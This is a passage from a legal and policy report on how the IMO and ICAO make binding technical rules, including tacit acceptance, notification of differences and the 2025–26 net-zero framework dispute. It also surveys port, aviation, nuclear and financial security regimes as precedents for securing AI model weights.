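Under the loosest test, a standard would count as generally accepted as soon as the competent organisation adopts it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) came close to this test in its 2023 statement, where it treated participation in its work as a sign of acceptance. The argument is stronger for the IMO, which usually adopts standards by consensus, than it would be for a body that adopts them over a minority's objections.

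The wording of UNCLOS suggests that establishing a standard does not by itself make it generally accepted. Article 211(2) refers to generally accepted rules and standards "established through the competent international organization or general diplomatic conference". If establishing a rule made it generally accepted, the drafters would not have needed both conditions.

States do not always accept the standards that the IMO adopts. Its Assembly adopted changes in 1971 and 1979 to the treaty on load lines, which limits how heavily owners may load their ships. Van Reenen found in 1981 that neither change had entered into force. If adoption alone made a standard generally accepted, a state would have had to follow loading rules that too few of the treaty's parties had accepted. It would also have to follow a recommendation that its delegates had supported because it was not binding. Governments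 would soon block such recommendations, and the IMO would lose a useful way to try out a standard before making it compulsory.

Sekimizu said in the 2014 lecture that the degree of international acceptance was decisive for what UNCLOS parties must apply, but did not go as far as the IMO's later statement. Of the four tests, practice fits the treaty best, and wide ratification is the most reliable proof of practice. A court that followed ITLOS's hint about legal instruments would usually reach the same result, but it might reject a non-binding code that nearly every state follows.

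### No more favourable treatment

Ships often have to meet a treaty's standards even if their flag state never joined it. Article 5(4) of MARPOL obliges parties to apply its requirements to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure "no more favourable treatment". Van Reenen points out that without this rule there would be a double standard. An owner could register a ship in a state outside the treaty, avoid the cost of compliance, and still trade with the treaty's parties.

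The rule binds the port state, which has joined MARPOL, and not the non-party. George Kasoulides, in Soons's volume, discusses a similar arrangement in the International Labour Organization's 1976 treaty on minimum standards in merchant ships. The organization's secretariat explained that the standard did not bind states outside the treaty, whose ships could always avoid the ports of states that had joined, but put them on notice that port inspectors might act. A ship in international trade, however, can hardly avoid the ports of 162 states.

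This pressure also gives governments a reason to join. Sekimizu noted that a party gains recognition for the certificates it issues and can take part in amending the treaty, while a state that stays out has to follow the rules anyway. But the pressure also makes state practice harder to interpret. If a non-party's ships comply only because foreign inspectors would otherwise detain them, their compliance is good evidence that port states accept the rules but much weaker evidence that the flag state does.

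### The sulphur limit

Suppose a state has joined UNCLOS but not MARPOL's Annex VI, and one of its cargo ships burns fuel containing 2% sulphur. Since January 2020, Annex VI has limited sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.50% by mass, with a stricter limit in some sea areas. Must the state make the ship comply with these limits?

Whether a state must match an emission limit for ships depends on which article of UNCLOS applies. In 2024, ITLOS applied Article 211 to emissions from ships, so a state's laws must at least match the limit if it is generally accepted. Sekimizu placed the IMO's work on air pollution under Articles 212 and 222. Article 212 only requires a state to take agreed standards into account, so under Article 212 alone, a state could consider the limit and decide against it.

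If a standard must be customary international law to count as generally accepted, the state is probably not bound by the 0.50% limit. Most governments that enforce the limit are carrying out a treaty they have joined, which does little to show that they think international law would require the limit without the treaty. A state that had objected to the limit from the start would have a further defence.

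Valenzuela's test gives the opposite answer. Under it, states that were party to UNCLOS but not to Annex VI would have had to meet the annex's standards as soon as it entered into force in May 2005, even though states outside the annex still had about 40% of world tonnage that January. A test of wide ratification would probably not have bound them in 2005. Annex VI has gained parties since then, so that test is much more likely to bind the state now, and a court would want the current figures.

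Under the ILA committee's test, the court would look at national fuel laws, port inspections and the fuel ships burn. If most states required 0.50% fuel and most ships used it, the flag state would have to require it too, and its past objections would not exempt it. Under the adoption test, the flag state's duty would date from the IMO's decision, even if most Annex VI parties had then rejected the new limit.

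The shipowner will probably buy cleaner fuel whichever test is right. If the ship calls at Rotterdam, the Netherlands must apply Annex VI to it under the rule against more favourable treatment. The choice of test determines the flag state's own obligations, such as whether it must pass a sulphur law and punish a ship that burns dirty fuel between ports in states that are not parties to the annex. It may also affect what a coastal state can do. Franckx reports the ILA committee's view that, between UNCLOS parties, generally accepted rules are automatically "applicable" ones. A coastal state could then enforce the limit against the ship within the powers UNCLOS gives it, even if the flag state had never accepted Annex VI.

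### When few states host the industry

Shipping has an unusual advantage here because almost every coastal country has some ships, and tonnage measures each country's share. Other industries are far more concentrated. If five states hosted an entire industry and all five followed a standard, acceptance would be 100% by share of the industry but under 3% by number of states. The same gap would arise for AI, because few states host frontier developers.

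The scholarship on shipping gives some support to counting states by their share of an activity. MARPOL could enter into force with only 15 states, provided they had half the world's merchant tonnage. Van Reenen noted that 15 of the 16 states with the largest tanker fleets had joined MARPOL's predecessor, the 1954 treaty on oil pollution. But Sohn, whose definition Harrison quotes, required the support of a large majority of all states, including nearly every state with a "special interest" in the rule. Under that definition, the hosts' agreement is necessary but not sufficient.

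Sohn's phrase also does not specify which states have a special interest. A state with a large tanker fleet plainly has one, and so does a state with no tankers whose beaches a spill would pollute, but tonnage measures only the first state's interest.

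## How do the IMO and ICAO make and update rules for states?

General acceptance is an uncertain way for a standard to become binding, because a court may have to count ratifications or survey what states do. Governments can avoid this problem by giving an organisation the power to make rules for them, as they have with the IMO and ICAO. Both organisations can change technical rules for well over a hundred states without every government ratifying the change, and both give states that object some way to opt out.

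### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

Under early shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted it. The IMO notes that amending a treaty therefore often required more acceptances than bringing it into force had. SOLAS, for example, needed 25 states to enter into force, but two thirds of its 162 parties in 2014 would be 108. The load line amendments of the 1970s stalled for this reason.

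In the 1970s the IMO began to use tacit acceptance, a procedure by which an amendment binds treaty parties on a set date unless enough of them object. Parties that don't respond therefore no longer delay an amendment, as they did before. The collision regulations, MARPOL and SOLAS all use this procedure.

SOLAS consists of a few short articles and a long annex with the engineering rules. Suppose a government wants lifeboats to carry a better radio beacon. Article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces, sets out these steps:

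1. **Proposal.** The IMO circulates the text to its members and to all SOLAS parties at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. **Adoption.** Every SOLAS party may take part, even one outside the IMO. Adoption needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present.
3. **Waiting period.** Governments have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year.
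4. **Objections.** The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least 50% of world gross tonnage.
5. **Entry into force.** Otherwise the amendment takes effect six months after the waiting period, for every party that has not objected.

With 162 parties, a quorum is 54, and two thirds of a quorum, or 36 governments, could adopt the beacon rule for everyone. Stopping it afterwards would take 55 objections, or fewer if the objectors had half the world's tonnage. A government that voted against the rule but missed the deadline for objecting would still have to follow it, which is one reason for the complaint that states never really consent to later amendments.

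MARPOL's Article 16 works in much the same way for its annexes. According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, parties have ten months to object, and an amendment fails if one third of them, or parties with 50% of world tonnage, do so. Otherwise it takes effect six months later, so the minimum is 16 months, the figure given by BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). MARPOL also lets the committee choose explicit acceptance for a particular amendment, an option that drew little attention until 2025.

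Tacit acceptance can bring rules into force years sooner than express acceptance. MARPOL's Annex VI took almost eight years to enter into force by express acceptance. In October 2008 the IMO used tacit acceptance to rewrite the annex and add the 0.50% sulphur limit, and the new version took effect in July 2010.

A SOLAS amendment does not bind a government that objects in time and maintains its objection. But other parties no longer have to accept certificates carried by that government's ships on the matters the amendment covers, so those ships are likely to have difficulties in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year after the amendment takes effect, and other parties must keep recognising its certificates. Amendments on ship structure normally apply only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect, which removes a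 common reason to object.

Tacit acceptance covers only technical rules. Changes to the SOLAS articles or to the annex chapter on surveys and certificates need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only the governments that accept them.

### From voluntary code to binding rule

The IMO can also use tacit acceptance to make guidance legally binding. In 1965 it adopted the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, a detailed, non-binding guide to packing, labelling and stowing cargo such as explosives and corrosive chemicals. SOLAS required each government to issue its own detailed instructions on dangerous cargo, and governments could use the code as a model.

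In May 2002 the Maritime Safety Committee amended the SOLAS annex to require ships carrying packaged dangerous goods to comply with the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code. Too few governments objected to stop the amendment, so the code became compulsory on 1 January 2004, except for a few parts that remained recommendations. The IMO's code on ship and port security became compulsory under SOLAS in the same way six months later.

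The 2002 amendment is a dynamic rule of reference, so it covers later changes to the code, but only those the IMO adopts under Article VIII. Without that condition, the committee could have rewritten a binding text by ordinary resolution, and governments would have had no chance to object. The IMO revises the code every two years, largely to reflect recommendations from a UN expert committee that covers all forms of transport. A revision it adopted in May 2024 became compulsory in January 2026.

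The code was easier to make mandatory because it had been a voluntary text for nearly forty years. Most shippers and ports already followed it, so the amendment required them to continue their existing practice. An untried standard added to SOLAS would probably meet more objections.

### Audits of IMO member states

A state can accept amendments without enforcing them, and the IMO had no way to check for most of its history. In 2006 it began auditing states that volunteered, and in January 2016 the audits became compulsory through amendments to SOLAS, MARPOL and several other treaties. These amendments also took effect by tacit acceptance, so states became subject to outside audits without signing a new treaty.

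Auditors measure each state against the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, which the IMO also made binding by reference. They check whether the state has passed the necessary laws, employs competent surveyors, investigates accidents and inspects foreign ships in its ports. The programme aims to audit every member about once every seven years. A state with failings must write a plan to correct them, and the auditors follow up, but the IMO cannot fine a state or suspend its ships. The IMO publishes combined findings from many audits without naming the states, which helps governments learn from each other's mistakes but puts little public pressure on any one of them.

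### How ICAO adopts a standard

ICAO's power comes from the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, which has 193 parties. Article 37 requires states to collaborate to achieve the highest practicable degree of uniformity in their aviation rules, and ICAO adopts standards and recommended practices (SARPs) for this purpose. The article lists subjects such as airworthiness, pilot licensing and air traffic control, but also covers any other matter of safety, regularity or efficiency that seems appropriate.

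The ICAO Council makes the rules. The ICAO Assembly elects the Council's 36 member states every three years and must give adequate representation to the states most important to air transport, those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and each region of the world. Article 54(l) requires the Council to adopt SARPs and, "for convenience", to designate them as annexes to the Convention.

Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council must vote to adopt a standard. The Council then sends the text to all parties, and it takes effect within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of the parties register disapproval. This means 24 governments, about one in eight, can adopt a standard, while 97 are needed to block it. Votes are not weighted by tonnage or air traffic. ICAO softens this rule by consulting all states before most votes and usually giving them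 at least three months to comment.

SARPs come in two grades, standards and recommended practices. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper from the Council to the Assembly, defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for safety or regularity and to which states "will conform". It defines a recommended practice as one whose uniform application is only "desirable" and to which states "will endeavour to conform". The Procedures for Air Navigation Services rank below standards, and ICAO says states have no duty under Article 38 to report departures from them.

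### Complying or giving notice

Article 38 lets states depart from a standard through a procedure called notification of differences. A state that finds it impracticable to comply, or considers different rules necessary, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days from adoption to give notice or say what it proposes to do. The Council then tells all other states.

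Each state decides for itself whether compliance with a standard is impracticable, and ICAO cannot reject its notice of a departure. A state can depart from a single sentence of an annex and follow the rest. Article 38 does not require notice of departures from recommended practices, though the Assembly urges states to report those too.

States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules on flight and manoeuvre over the high seas. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention requires each state to make aircraft in its territory, and its own aircraft anywhere, obey the local rules on flight and manoeuvre. Each state must keep its own rules as uniform as possible with ICAO's, but over the high seas the rules in force "shall be those established under this Convention". No state is sovereign there, so there are no local rules, and aircraft need common rules to avoid collisions. The restriction covers only rules on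 flight and manoeuvre. The Convention does not apply to military, customs and police aircraft, for which states promise only to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft.

Elsewhere a state may depart from a standard, but doing so can have commercial consequences. For example, a country may lawfully license airline pilots with less training than the ICAO minimum if it notifies ICAO of the difference. However, Article 33 obliges other states to recognise a licence or an airworthiness certificate only if the requirements behind it are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. Article 39 requires a note on the licence listing every point on which its holder falls short. Under Article 40, the pilot may then fly internationally only with the permission of each state whose territory the aircraft enters. The country's airlines could therefore lose international routes, although its pilots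 could still fly domestically.

### Are ICAO standards binding?

Abeyratne (2023), in *Current Legal Problems in Interpreting International Civil Aviation Law*, argues that the Chicago Convention lets the Council adopt annexes but removes any legal obligation to follow the standards in them. The Convention's text gives this argument considerable support. It makes the standards annexes only "for convenience", and it is hard to call them duties when any state can depart from them at will by sending a letter.

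The opposing argument is that the annexes bind states that do not give notice. Under Article 38 a state may depart from a standard only if it gives notice, and ICAO's definition of a standard makes notice compulsory whenever a state cannot conform. Under Article 84 the Council may also decide disputes about the interpretation or application of the annexes, and it would have little to decide if they created no obligations.

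The text is best read as requiring a state to either comply or give notice. A state that does neither breaches at least Article 38. Abeyratne's description fits a state that has given notice, but it is too broad for one that has not. It also does not fit the rules of the air over the high seas, where giving notice does not change a state's obligations.

Judges have had few chances to settle the legal status of the annexes. Disputes go first to the Council, and a party can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice. A state in default can lose its vote at ICAO. But according to Abeyratne, South Korea told the Assembly in 2022 that the Council had never decided a dispute and worked better as a mediator. In May 2025 the Council ruled against Russia over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. That ruling rested on the Convention's own ban on using weapons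 against civil aircraft, so it did not settle the status of the annexes.

### How well states comply and notify

ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999, and the results on notification of differences have been poor. In 2013 the Council told the Assembly that notification was "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to notify differences had no effective process for identifying them. Of the states audited, 52% had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Frequent amendments, translation problems and vaguely worded standards made the work harder.

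ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states had reported. In some cases publication took an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable, and the longest delay was 45 months, so a pilot or airline consulting the list could be relying on outdated information. ICAO has since moved to electronic filing and proposed making differences easier to see, except those from Annex 17, on aviation security.

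These figures are old, and they describe how states report rather than how many departures go unreported. But in 2022, a draft resolution that the United States put to the ICAO Assembly still recorded that many states struggle to meet their duties under Articles 37 and 38. The United States blamed this partly on the standards themselves. Some had start dates that could not have been met worldwide, including rules on tracking aircraft in distress and on cockpit recorders that store 25 hours of sound. The US paper suggested issuing some requirements as recommended practices first and upgrading them later, much as the IMO did with dangerous goods.

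Pressure to comply comes largely from other governments. The United States assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards, and if a country's authority fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States. The European Union bans some airlines, and sometimes every airline that a country supervises. These decisions matter more than the wording of Article 38 to a government that wants its airlines to fly to the United States or the European Union.

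### The net-zero framework

MARPOL amendments are usually small and uncontroversial, so it is easy to treat states' silence as consent. The IMO's net-zero framework, a draft amendment to Annex VI, is large and controversial. It would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel. Ships that exceeded the limits would need to be covered by purchased "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries, among other purposes. BIMCO records that several governments doubted whether MARPOL could contain this kind of economic measure, while the IMO's legal division advised that it could if the parties so decided.

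The IMO approved the draft amendment in April 2025, with the United States absent and many states abstaining. It planned to adopt the amendment at an extraordinary session that October, so that it could enter into force by tacit acceptance in late 2027.

At the October session the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance instead, which would require two thirds of the parties to write to the IMO to accept the amendment before it could take effect. According to Lloyd's List, the American delegation argued that the slower procedure suited a measure that divided members so deeply, and accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Denmark, Canada, India, Kenya and others wanted to keep tacit acceptance, replying that the IMO had relied on it for 50 years and that nobody had questioned it while drafting the framework. China had voted for the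 framework the day before but seemed to favour explicit acceptance.

The choice mattered because governments that did nothing would block the framework under explicit acceptance but let it through under tacit acceptance. Only parties to Annex VI can vote on its amendments, and ENGINE's *US ramps up pressure but hope lingers at the IMO* put these at 108 of the IMO's 176 members. Explicit acceptance would have needed 72 of them to act. Under tacit acceptance, an adopted amendment would enter into force unless 36 objected, or a smaller number with half the world's tonnage. The draft also contained fixed dates, starting with a first monitoring year in 2028. BIMCO warned that if explicit acceptance took too long, some requirements might apply retroactively by the time they entered into force.

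The committee never voted on the procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and 57 countries supported the motion on 17 October 2025. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) describes this as a slim majority. BIMCO stressed that the absence of a decision sets no precedent, so tacit acceptance remains the norm.

The dispute resumed in 2026. In March the United States asked the IMO to "end consideration" of the framework (ENGINE, *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). Its submission also called tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" (Shipping Telegraph, *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*). Between 55 and 59 states supported the framework at the spring meeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net Zero Framework*. The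 framework remained largely intact after another round of talks in September (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, 2026).

Members had reserved 4 December 2026 for the adoption vote, but the IMO used the day for ordinary negotiations. By then, several delegations were arguing that mandatory contributions fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The meeting ended with an outline for a new legal text, which states will negotiate in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the new rules would enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period would start in January 2030.

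The outline is weaker than the framework. It replaces two sets of fuel targets with one, at least at first, and leaves the target levels undecided, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund.

Tacit acceptance begins only after adoption, so it could not have saved the framework. With 57 votes in favour, the framework would have passed only if no more than 28 parties voted against it. The 57 countries that chose to adjourn would not all have voted no, but the margin was thin. Even after adoption, opponents would have had a fair chance of blocking the framework through the tonnage threshold, because they included Liberia and Panama, which have two of the largest ship registers in the world. According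 to Gao, the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, also argued against forcing a vote, because a decision at the expense of unity would complicate the guidelines and certification arrangements that have to follow.

### Who can opt out, and at what cost

| | IMO: SOLAS and MARPOL annexes | ICAO: standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts a change | Two thirds of the parties present and voting | Two thirds of the 36-state Council |
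| What stops it for everyone | Objections from about a third of the parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Disapproval by a majority of the 193 parties |
| How one state opts out | It objects before the deadline | It notifies a difference |
| When the exit closes | Before the amendment takes effect | Never, except over the high seas |
| What opting out costs | Foreign ports may reject its ships' certificates or apply the rule anyway | Other states may refuse its licences and certificates |

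States have more say over a rule before adoption at the IMO than at ICAO, but less freedom afterwards. At the IMO, every treaty party can vote, and states with large fleets can together block a rule through the tonnage test, but a government that misses the deadline for objecting cannot object later. At ICAO, most states have no vote on adoption, but each can depart from a standard when its circumstances change.

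For both organisations, the consequences of opting out depend on how much a state's ships or aircraft travel internationally. A country whose small aircraft never leave its airspace can depart from a licensing standard with almost no consequences. A flag state whose tankers trade worldwide gains very little by objecting to a MARPOL amendment, because MARPOL treats it as a non-party for that amendment, and the rule against more favourable treatment of non-parties' ships then applies to its fleet. An objection by the United States alone would not have kept the net-zero framework's costs out of its trade, which may be why it tried to stop the framework for everyone.

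A state that objects to an amended pollution standard at the IMO may still be legally bound by it, because Article 211(2) of UNCLOS can bind parties to standards that become generally accepted.

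## Which security standards have already become binding on states?

Most IMO and ICAO rules guard against accidents, but security standards guard against attackers, who can read the standards and look for gaps. Governments therefore have to hold each other to these standards while keeping much of the evidence of compliance secret, a problem that hardly arises with rules on hull thickness. They have tackled this problem for ports, airports and nuclear material. These are the closest precedents for protecting AI model weights, because in each case the state has to make private operators defend something against deliberate attack.

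### The ship and port security code

The International Ship and Port Facility Security Code (ISPS Code) was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. That November the IMO Assembly agreed unanimously to develop new security measures. The Maritime Safety Committee drafted them, and a conference of SOLAS parties adopted the code in December 2002. It became binding in July 2004. SOLAS had been a treaty about ships, but governments extended it to port facilities because, according to the code's preamble, this was the fastest way to bring the measures into force.

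Chapter XI-2 of SOLAS requires ships, shipping companies and port facilities to comply with Part A of the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code, "taking into account" the guidance in Part B. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004* (2004) reproduces both the chapter and the code. Changes to Part A go through tacit acceptance, while the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can amend Part B under its ordinary rules of procedure. If a court read "taking into account" here as ITLOS read it in UNCLOS, a ship operator could depart from Part B but could not ignore it.

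Part A mostly prescribes a process. At a container terminal, for example, the government must ensure that someone assesses the terminal's weak points and that the terminal has a security plan, and it must approve both. The government sets a security level, from 1 (the everyday minimum) to 3 (an attack is probable or imminent), and tells the terminal what its plan must cover at each level. A ship needs a similar plan, which its flag state approves, and a certificate showing that it complies. Governments may delegate some of this work to private security organisations, but they must set the security level and approve a port's plan themselves. A firm that helped write a ship's plan may not approve it.

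Foreign port officers first check a ship's certificate and must accept a valid one unless they have clear grounds to believe that the ship does not comply. If they have such grounds, they can inspect the ship, delay it, detain it or expel it from port, though the ship is entitled to compensation for undue delay.

Ports get much less outside scrutiny. The government that approves a terminal's security plan also judges whether the terminal follows it, and it sends the IMO a list of approved plans without their contents. Ports face some indirect pressure because a ship must keep security records for its last ten port calls, and a government can ask for them before letting the ship in. The US Coast Guard also visits foreign ports and imposes extra conditions on ships arriving from those with poor security.

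The plans stay secret, even from most inspectors. An officer who suspects a violation may read the relevant sections only if there is no other way to check, and only with the consent of the ship's master or flag state. For the most sensitive sections, such as the restricted areas and the location of the silent alarm buttons, the flag state must agree. Port states therefore rely heavily on a certificate for a plan they have not read, and the certificate is only as reliable as the flag state's own checks.

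The European Union filled some of these gaps for its own members. It made selected paragraphs of Part B compulsory, including minimum standards for security assessments and the frequency of drills. It also gave the European Commission power to inspect a sample of ports. A member state has three months to explain how it will fix any failings. The inspection reports are secret and go only to those who need to know.

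Governments are now arguing about whether the code is out of date. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) records a paper in which the United States noted that the code had not been significantly revised since 2002 and called for a review in light of organised crime. Some delegations suggested moving parts of Part B into Part A. Others replied that the code was written to stop terrorism, that its drafters made it broad on purpose, and that it had gone unrevised because it worked.

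One delegation noted that officers seized 121 tonnes of cocaine at Antwerp in 2023, with little effect on the gangs. Criminals evidently still exploit a port that operates under the code, although the size of the seizure also reflects how hard customs officers are looking. The committee only invited proposals. Tacit acceptance makes the code easy to amend, but governments must first want to change it.

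### Cyber rules for shipping

The IMO has handled computer security more cautiously. Its guidelines on maritime cyber risk management are non-binding, but in 2017 its Maritime Safety Committee tied the subject to an existing duty. SOLAS requires shipping companies to run a safety management system, which the flag state audits and certifies. The committee affirmed in a resolution that an approved system should take account of cyber risk, and encouraged governments to check this from a company's first annual audit after 1 January 2021.

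This required no treaty change. A government that accepts the committee's reading can refuse to certify a company that ignores cyber risks, just as it could refuse one that ignores fire risks. The drawback is that each government decides for itself how much cyber protection is enough. Under Part B of the ISPS Code, assessors should also consider computer systems and networks, and the EU has made those paragraphs binding on its members.

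In the European Commission's *Union submission to the 50th session* (2026), the Commission and all 27 EU members complained that states and companies approach maritime cybersecurity inconsistently. Existing IMO instruments predate much of the technology, and governments disagree on which of them should cover it. The submission proposed a new, voluntary maritime cyber code that would set goals and leave the methods open, followed by a trial period in which governments and industry could learn from using it.

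The IMO took up the proposal and aims to finish the code in 2028, after a joint expert group meets in 2027. The dangerous goods code also began as a voluntary text.

A narrower binding rule may come sooner. In 2026 the IMO's Facilitation Committee approved draft treaty amendments that would require cybersecurity measures for maritime single windows, the government portals through which ships file their arrival papers. It could adopt them at its next session. Governments would then have a treaty duty to protect their portals, while the new code for ships and ports remained voluntary.

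### Aviation security

ICAO's Council adopted Annex 17, the annex on aviation security, in 1974 after a wave of hijackings. Like the other annexes, it requires a state to comply with each standard or notify ICAO of any difference. The state must appoint a responsible authority, write a national security programme, and make airports and airlines carry it out, for example by screening passengers and vetting staff. It must also inspect and test their security measures itself.

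Standard 4.9.1, on cyber threats, requires each state to ensure that operators identify their critical computer systems and data, assess the risks, and protect them accordingly. ICAO upgraded this from a recommended practice in 2018. A separate recommended practice suggests measures such as separating networks and limiting remote access, but the fuller explanation is in a chapter of ICAO's Aviation Security Manual. ICAO's *Guidance Material* shows that the manual is a restricted document.

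The duty is therefore short and public, while much of the detail is advisory and not public. This keeps useful information from attackers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to argue that a state has fallen short, because they cannot read the best evidence of what good protection looks like.

Inspectors have had trouble with the standard too. A general requirement to protect critical systems is easy to adopt, but inspectors need to know what to look for. In January 2026, more than seven years after the upgrade, the European Civil Aviation Conference was still drafting advice on how to audit and inspect aviation cybersecurity (ECAC, 2026). Its member states had asked for more guidance on overseeing it. ICAO has also told its Assembly that cyber threats to aviation call for a more harmonised global approach.

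ICAO has audited states' aviation security since 2002. The audited state gets the full report, and other member states see a summary of how well that state carries out its duties. If auditors find a serious security concern that the state doesn't promptly fix, ICAO alerts the other members. The public sees very little of this information.

National governments also run their own checks. US law requires the Transportation Security Administration to assess foreign airports that have direct flights to the United States, using at least the Annex 17 standards and appropriate recommended practices in effect at the time of the assessment. If an airport fails and does not improve, the US government can restrict or stop the flights. A recommended practice, which ICAO describes only as desirable, can therefore become a condition of flying to the United States.

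### Nuclear material

Nuclear security has a detailed standard and a binding treaty, but governments have kept the standard out of the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, publishes the standard, which is known by its document number, INFCIRC/225. An expert panel wrote the first version in 1972, and member states' experts have revised it five times, most recently in 2011.

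The recommendations in INFCIRC/225 do not bind states by themselves. The document sorts nuclear material by how useful it would be for a bomb. For material in the top category, such as two kilograms of plutonium, it recommends an inner area within a larger protected area, guards around the clock, and a permanently staffed alarm station. It also recommends protecting the computers that run security and accounting systems.

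The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally set protection requirements for material in international transport. The *Amendment to the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2005) extended them to material and facilities inside each country. A party must now maintain a system of protection against theft and sabotage, with laws and a regulator. It must also apply twelve fundamental principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One gives the main responsibility for security to the companies that hold nuclear licences. Others require several layers of defence and a level of protection that matches the threat.

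These principles would fit on two pages and contain no figures for guards, barriers or response times, so a state could follow them all and still have weaker security than INFCIRC/225 recommends. Even with such light content, the amendment took until May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption, to be ratified by the required two thirds of the convention's parties. The ISPS Code entered into force 19 months after its adoption.

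The convention does not provide for inspections of states. Parties inform the IAEA of their laws and attend review conferences, and a state may invite an IAEA team to advise it, usually in confidence. The convention provides for settling disputes by negotiation, then by arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a party can opt out of arbitration and the Court. A claimant would also need evidence about another country's nuclear security, which that country would have strong reasons to withhold.

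Detailed security standards acquire legal force when one country wants to buy nuclear technology from another. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* that US law requires a bilateral agreement before any significant civilian nuclear export. A country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state must normally guarantee the physical security of what it receives. Adequate security is also a condition of each export licence, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues. The *Physical security standards* section of the NRC's export rules requires protection in the receiving country "at least comparable" to the recommendations in INFCIRC/225.

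Other supply agreements name INFCIRC/225 directly. Law Insider's *Physical Protection* reproduces a clause requiring protection of the transferred material and equipment "at a level not lower than the level set out in" INFCIRC/225/Rev.4. The clause turns the recommendations into a legal minimum, much as the strict reference clauses in UNCLOS do. It also covers "any subsequent amendments thereto accepted by the Parties", so when the IAEA published the fifth revision in 2011, the parties to such an agreement could stay with the fourth until both accepted the new one.

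The NRC rule refers to the "current version" of the IAEA document but identifies that version as Revision 5, of January 2011, so it does not update automatically. Some agreements under which the IAEA provides technical assistance follow later revisions automatically, but the receiving government agrees only to be guided by the recommendations. In these examples, governments accepted strict duties only when the text was fixed.

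A contractual minimum does not guarantee good security. The supplier can refuse further exports to a country that protects its material badly, but that threat is weaker once the reactor is running.

INFCIRC/225 is public, but it reveals little to an attacker about any particular site. It recommends that each state define a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, such as their number and weapons. Two countries can therefore follow the same recommendations and prepare for very different attacks. States keep their design basis threats secret, along with operators' plans for defending against them.

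### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council imposed obligations more directly in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan publicly admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries. Resolution 1540 aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all UN members without ratification. The duties therefore also applied to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

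Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to adopt "appropriate effective" measures to account for, secure and physically protect weapons-related materials. It does not define the phrase or name a standard. States can therefore adopt different measures, since a country with one research reactor does not need the same defences as one with bomb factories. This flexibility probably also helped secure a unanimous vote. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour but objected to the Council legislating for the world.

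Because the wording is vague, almost any state with a relevant law can say it complies. A committee of the Council's members, with a small group of experts, collects states' reports and records their laws in a long table of yes-or-no questions. More than 180 states have reported at least once. But the table mainly shows that a law exists, and the committee does not inspect sites or investigate violations, so a state can fill in its entry without making its storerooms any safer.

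Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, has argued that the phrase already has more content than governments admit. He considers security "effective" only if it can defeat the kinds of attack that terrorists and thieves have shown they can mount. This reading of the word is persuasive, but the Council has not adopted it, and no court has ruled on what the phrase requires. A judge would at least have INFCIRC/225 to consult for nuclear material. There is no international security standard of comparable status for dangerous biological agents.

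### The Financial Action Task Force

States widely comply with the forty recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), although these are not legally binding, by treaty or otherwise. The G7 governments set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Its recommendations are quite specific. For example, governments should make banks identify their customers, report suspicious transactions and keep records for at least five years.

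More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations through the FATF or its regional partner bodies. Assessors from other governments visit each one and grade it on every recommendation. Since 2013 they have also graded whether its system works in practice, because some countries had passed the right laws but not used them. The FATF publishes the results and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them.

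A listing can make foreign banks and investors warier of a country, and governments act as if it harms them. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, passed a series of new laws to get off it.

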